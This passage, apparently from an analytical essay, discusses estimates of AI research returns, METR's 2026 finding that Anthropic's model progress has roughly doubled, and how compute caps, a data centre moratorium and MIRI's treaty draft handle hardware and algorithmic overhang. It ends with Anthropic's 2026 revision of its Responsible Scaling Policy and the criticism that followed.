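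Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models a larger loop in which AI gradually automates tasks across the economy while software, chips and spending all keep growing. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. He also found that *r* had been about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for GPUs, although both figures may be too high. Returns to chip research have therefore been even better than returns to software research, but new chips have to be manufactured. Better software can run on existing chips as soon as it is ready, which is why the fastest scenarios leave out hardware improvements.

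### Experiments need computing too

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. All the estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so much of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra hardware. If so, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

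Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to put numbers on this in early 2025. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which implies:

Research progress ∝ compute^0.4 × labour^0.6

He estimated that compute had grown fourfold a year, effective labour 1.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3.5-fold. A reader corrected his calculation from there, and Greenblatt accepted the correction. The combined research input grew by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or 2.3-fold a year. Software therefore doubled about 1.5 times for each doubling of the combined input. If only labour can grow, the return is 0.6 times as large:

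*r* = 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

That is just below the threshold, but the calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency only doubles the research labour the chips can supply. Better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, and Greenblatt came to think that the gain in labour was probably closer to the square of the gain in efficiency, which would double *r* to 1.8. He put the chance that a large software-only explosion is possible at roughly 50%, where "large" meant about five years' worth of extra algorithmic progress.

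Greenblatt's formula may also overstate how much extra labour speeds up research. With compute fixed, it implies that 1,000 times as much labour makes research 63 times as fast, and it puts no upper limit on the speedup. If some experiments are indispensable and cannot run any faster, they limit the speedup however much labour is added.

Forethought has several replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before a run starts and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. Improvements to prompts, or to the software that lets a model use tools, take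 little compute.

These replies are weaker for algorithms whose advantage appears only at large scale, as seems partly true of the transformer. In the past, each increase in hardware let researchers look for better methods at scales nobody had yet explored. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching the same scales, and they might run out of good ideas much sooner. This seems the best reason to expect *r* to be lower in a software explosion than it has been historically.

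Training a new model also takes months, which could slow the loop even if *r* is above 1. Forethought answers that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. Retraining would then delay an explosion but probably not prevent one.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

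METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct public evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

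METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

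Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in research labour. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Faster progress has used up the easy ideas sooner, so she guessed that the gain is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12-fold.

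Cotra's tenfold gain is equivalent to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, for the reason Sandberg gave in 2010. Ten times the labour only doubles the rate of progress in her figures, so compute may already hold research back strongly. But she assumed, rather than measured, that labour and experiments matter equally.

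Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less than half the credit for the speedup. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a later model of Greenblatt's, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double the rate of progress in that model, labour has to rise about 3.5-fold alone, but only twofold if research compute also doubles. METR's finding about training compute does not settle how much of the speedup came from research compute, because experiments use separate compute.

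None of this measures *r* for a company with fixed hardware, because a jump in research labour speeds up progress for a while whatever *r* is. Measuring *r* would require holding a company's chips constant and checking whether each doubling took less time than the one before, but Anthropic's chips were not constant. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

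*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop with three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thought METR's findings made the first link look much stronger than he had expected. They also ruled out the view, which he had seen economists endorse, that a shortage of compute would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour. But the shortage could still become severe later, which he had always considered the most plausible version of the objection. Overall, he moved moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion.

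Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against a low *r*, but it covers only about a year of faster progress, and fixed hardware might create bottlenecks that a growing company doesn't face.

### Comparison with the classical argument

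Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have recognized much of the modern argument, including the copies that help to improve the AI. The threshold at *r* = 1 corresponds to the critical size of Yudkowsky's pile of uranium. Bostrom could not measure recalcitrance, but *r*, which describes how much more effort each doubling of software takes, is an attempt to measure something very similar.

The surplus now comes from the chips that train the AI and from algorithms that keep getting more out of those chips, rather than from years of waiting for software, as in the classical argument. It requires neither a long delay nor a single decisive insight. Forethought's scenario consists of ordinary small improvements that arrive faster and faster, so Christiano's argument that a slightly worse system comes first does not rule it out.

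The advice to hurry is also much weaker. Shulman and Sandberg expected early AI to have a gentle takeoff because it would have little spare hardware, but an AI that arrives early still has the cluster that trained it. Forethought even thinks an explosion is more likely if AI automates research sooner, because people will then have found fewer of the easy improvements and *r* will have had less time to fall.

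## How pause proposals try to prevent an overhang

A pause can cover training, chips, research or all three, and whatever it leaves out keeps improving. Developers use some of that improvement in models that are still legal. The rest builds up until the pause ends, when they can use it too.

Suppose a pause lasts four years. Computing per dollar rises 49% a year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and nobody spends more on a training run than they do today. By the end, hardware has improved about fivefold and algorithms 81-fold, which makes about 400-fold together. The design of the pause decides when developers get those gains in effective compute:

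| Design | Gain during the pause | Further gain when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap fixed at the size of today's largest run | 81-fold | 5-fold |
| Cap that falls threefold a year | None | 400-fold |
| Cap that rises 49% a year | 400-fold | None |
| No new data centres | At least 81-fold | 5-fold, but only as developers install new chips |
| Halt on large runs, research and chip design | None | None |

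The table assumes that everyone obeys, that algorithms improve as fast under a cap as without one, and that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. If some methods help only at large scale, part of the 81-fold gain under a fixed cap would come on the last day instead of earlier. Still, the LessWrong commenter who predicted a 32,000-fold jump after three years counted algorithmic gains that developers could mostly have used before then.

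### A cap on training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft that Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote with a co-author. Its main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of compute, and its stated purpose is to end the race to "godlike AI". The cap itself does not limit chip production or research. The open letter of March 2023 also left chip makers free to continue.

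A cap on training is the least disruptive kind of pause because customers keep their existing AI services, chip makers keep selling, and researchers keep their jobs. But as soon as the cap ends, developers can switch many of their new chips from serving customers to training.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, warned in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that lifting a temporary ban on large training runs might lead to "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense international race. He thought such a ban could fail if developers found a way of scaling that the law did not cover, if governments accepted safeguards that looked good but were inadequate, or if people decided that the ban's supporters had raised a false alarm.

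If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause that also stopped the production of chips for large training runs and any research that could make general AI much more capable. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) likewise thought that a long, well-enforced global pause, including a moratorium on some kinds of hardware, could greatly reduce risk if the world were united behind it. He thought a Western pause that covered only training would have more ambiguous effects.

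Karnofsky would probably have welcomed an American cap on training, even if it left hardware out, provided it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could show that the risks were low. He would have opposed a poorly enforced cap imposed by executive order, because the next president might well cancel it. Both caps would let the same chips and algorithms accumulate, but the second would be more likely to end suddenly. Karnofsky also hoped the first would persuade other countries to take the risks seriously, though he had very low confidence in his judgement.

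### Caps that move

AI keeps improving under a fixed cap on compute, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Regulators who want to stop progress therefore have to keep lowering the cap. This makes the pause more effective but the overhang much larger, because the improvements that developers were barred from using all become usable when the restrictions end. In the table, a falling cap delays the whole 400-fold gain until the last day.

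A cap on unmonitored chips can quickly become outdated as algorithms improve. The most detailed draft of a pause treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. It would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year unless governments restrict research. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would have to fall that far in just over a year. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

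A rising cap would let developers use the accumulated hardware a little at a time. Karnofsky suggested small increases in scale, each followed by another pause, perhaps over decades. Researchers could study the results of each increase before allowing the next. Ideally, the cap would rise until it exceeded what developers could afford, so it would stop constraining them without ending on a particular day.

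To catch up with hardware, the cap has to rise faster than hardware improves. After a four-year freeze, for example, a cap that rose 2.2-fold a year would catch up in another four years. But dangerous AI may arrive while the cap is still rising, so regulators have to know when to stop raising it. Karnofsky wanted tests good enough to give early warning of dangerous abilities, but Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A government under pressure from industry or a foreign rival could also raise the cap too quickly, as Belrose feared.

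### Chips and data centres

Limits on hardware address the overhang more directly, because developers cannot train on chips that nobody has made or installed. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define, and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI. At about 1,000 watts per chip, 20 megawatts could power at most 20,000 chips.

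The bill's sponsors present it as a limit on AI itself. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office called it a pause that would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither the Senate bill nor the announcement from Sanders's office mentions overhang.

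The moratorium bill does not limit training, so developers could keep doing larger runs by taking chips from customers and experiments. This would use up their training overhang, which for OpenAI was nearly a factor of ten at the end of 2025. Algorithms would also keep improving, and developers could use the improvements immediately. When the moratorium ended, AI might have progressed a good deal, but the country's data centres would have little unused hardware.

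The moratorium would end once Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products, protecting workers and dealing with the effects of data centres on electricity bills, the climate and local communities. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. None of the conditions limits how fast construction may resume. But developers would have to build or upgrade sites before they could use better chips, so the gains would mostly arrive gradually. The main exceptions would be half-finished sites, which the bill would also freeze but builders could complete sooner, and any chips that companies stockpiled during the moratorium.

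A national moratorium could fail if developers built elsewhere. To prevent this, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without similar laws. The ban would affect American chip companies much more than Chinese ones. It might also lead foreign manufacturers to build chips without American technology, and those chips would still exist after the moratorium.

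Stopping chip production would leave an even smaller overhang, because a five-year delay in opening a chip factory is harder to make up than a delay in software work. It would also cost much more. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2023 post, Greenblatt wrote that a hardware pause of more than ten years would probably destroy companies like Nvidia and seriously damage TSMC. He expected large job losses and a fall in the stock market, and doubted that the public would accept them. Someone replied that the damage would depend on the details, since rules for monitoring chips might also create demand for new products from existing companies.

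### Stopping research as well

The MIRI draft combines limits on training, control of chips and a ban on some research. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from inspectors.
- Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored data centre.
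- Inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to its data centre.
- Nobody may do research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, make it much cheaper to train, or produce better AI chips.

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same thresholds, even though the largest models of 2026 probably used about 1,300 times the compute limit for new models. A data centre the size of xAI's Colossus in early 2025 would reach that limit in under five hours.

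By the usual definition, such a low limit creates a training overhang of three orders of magnitude on the day it takes effect. But people could keep using existing models, and if governments later allowed runs as large as today's, developers without better algorithms could only make models much like those. The ban on research matters so much to the design because if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's largest in about six and a half years. At tenfold a year, it would take just over three years.

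The draft addresses the overhang problem under the name "breakout", meaning an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it, though its articles do not use the word "overhang". The coalition's leaders may limit the number of AI chips that factories make each year. The limit should allow companies to replace old chips and expand a little, but prevent a stockpile that a country could use after leaving the agreement.

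This limit is optional, and both the United States and China would have to agree to it. Without it, factories could keep filling monitored data centres with chips of existing designs, and the classical overhang would grow throughout the pause. The authors also considered shutting down chip production and destroying existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided that this longer warning was not clearly worth losing the benefits of current AI, because they thought inspectors could monitor the chips well enough.

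Inspectors might also make the chips harder to switch to training. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables can serve customers but is of little use for large training runs. Anyone who broke the agreement would have to replace the cables first, which would take some time and which inspectors might notice.

The agreement has no end date. The draft suggests lifting its restrictions when researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. It also suggests that a single, globally monitored project then develop AI cautiously. That would prevent a race to use up the overhang, provided governments gave the project sole control of the chips.

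A country could instead leave after giving twelve months' notice. It would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. But a government that left to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, and the authors point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Their last resort is sabotage or military action. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

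Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement has drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their powers over chips and researchers. They think the risk of authoritarian rule is greater without an agreement, because a few people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

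The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI. Governments could interview those people and track where they work. But a small group with an entirely different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers, and would be much harder to find.

The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much of the forbidden research themselves. According to the draft, this was true in August 2025, but once it stopped being true, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as which models they trained. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it has stopped being true or soon will. If an agreement left today's models running on millions of chips without strict control of what they did, it could allow a great deal of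 secret algorithmic progress, which people who broke the agreement could then use all at once.

### From overhang to rivals

Some people still use the overhang argument against particular kinds of pause, as Forethought does in its criticism of Plan A. OpenAI relied on the argument in 2023 but has since given other reasons for its build-out.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, and it did not cite overhang as a reason. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits the company to pausing alone whenever safeguards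 are inadequate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one company paused and the others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

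Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. It was often unclear whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, so the company could not make a convincing public case that the danger was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as protecting them from theft by the most capable governments.

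Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy, explained his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that the old rules put pressure on staff to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because any other conclusion could force the company to stop. He thought a company that paused alone in 2026 would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire people. He also thought the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a draw. He could imagine situations in which pausing alone would be right, but did not trust anyone to define them in advance. The 2026 post does not mention his 2023 warning that progress might be extraordinarily fast after a partial pause.

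Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some of them now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic quoted someone who had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises but was sad to see Karnofsky avoid responsibility for the lack of regulation.

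Karnofsky answered the charge of a broken promise by saying that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said that companies would delay development "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. The commenter thought it would be strange if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". GovAI's description of the old policy supports the critics, at least on how an ordinary reader would have understood it.

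The argument about rivals partly conflicts with the overhang argument, because if companies caught up fully after a pause, one that paused alone would soon regain its position. Anyone who thinks pausing alone would be a lasting setback must therefore expect catch-up to be incomplete, at least for a single company, since its rivals could keep buying chips and hiring its staff.

Competition is also no reason to reject a pause that everyone joins. Sanders's office points out that in early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. If overhang were their main worry, a worldwide pause should worry them at least as much as a pause by one company, since every developer would be waiting to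 use the same accumulated hardware.

The main practical objection to a worldwide pause is enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Most of their draft is therefore about finding chips, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers.
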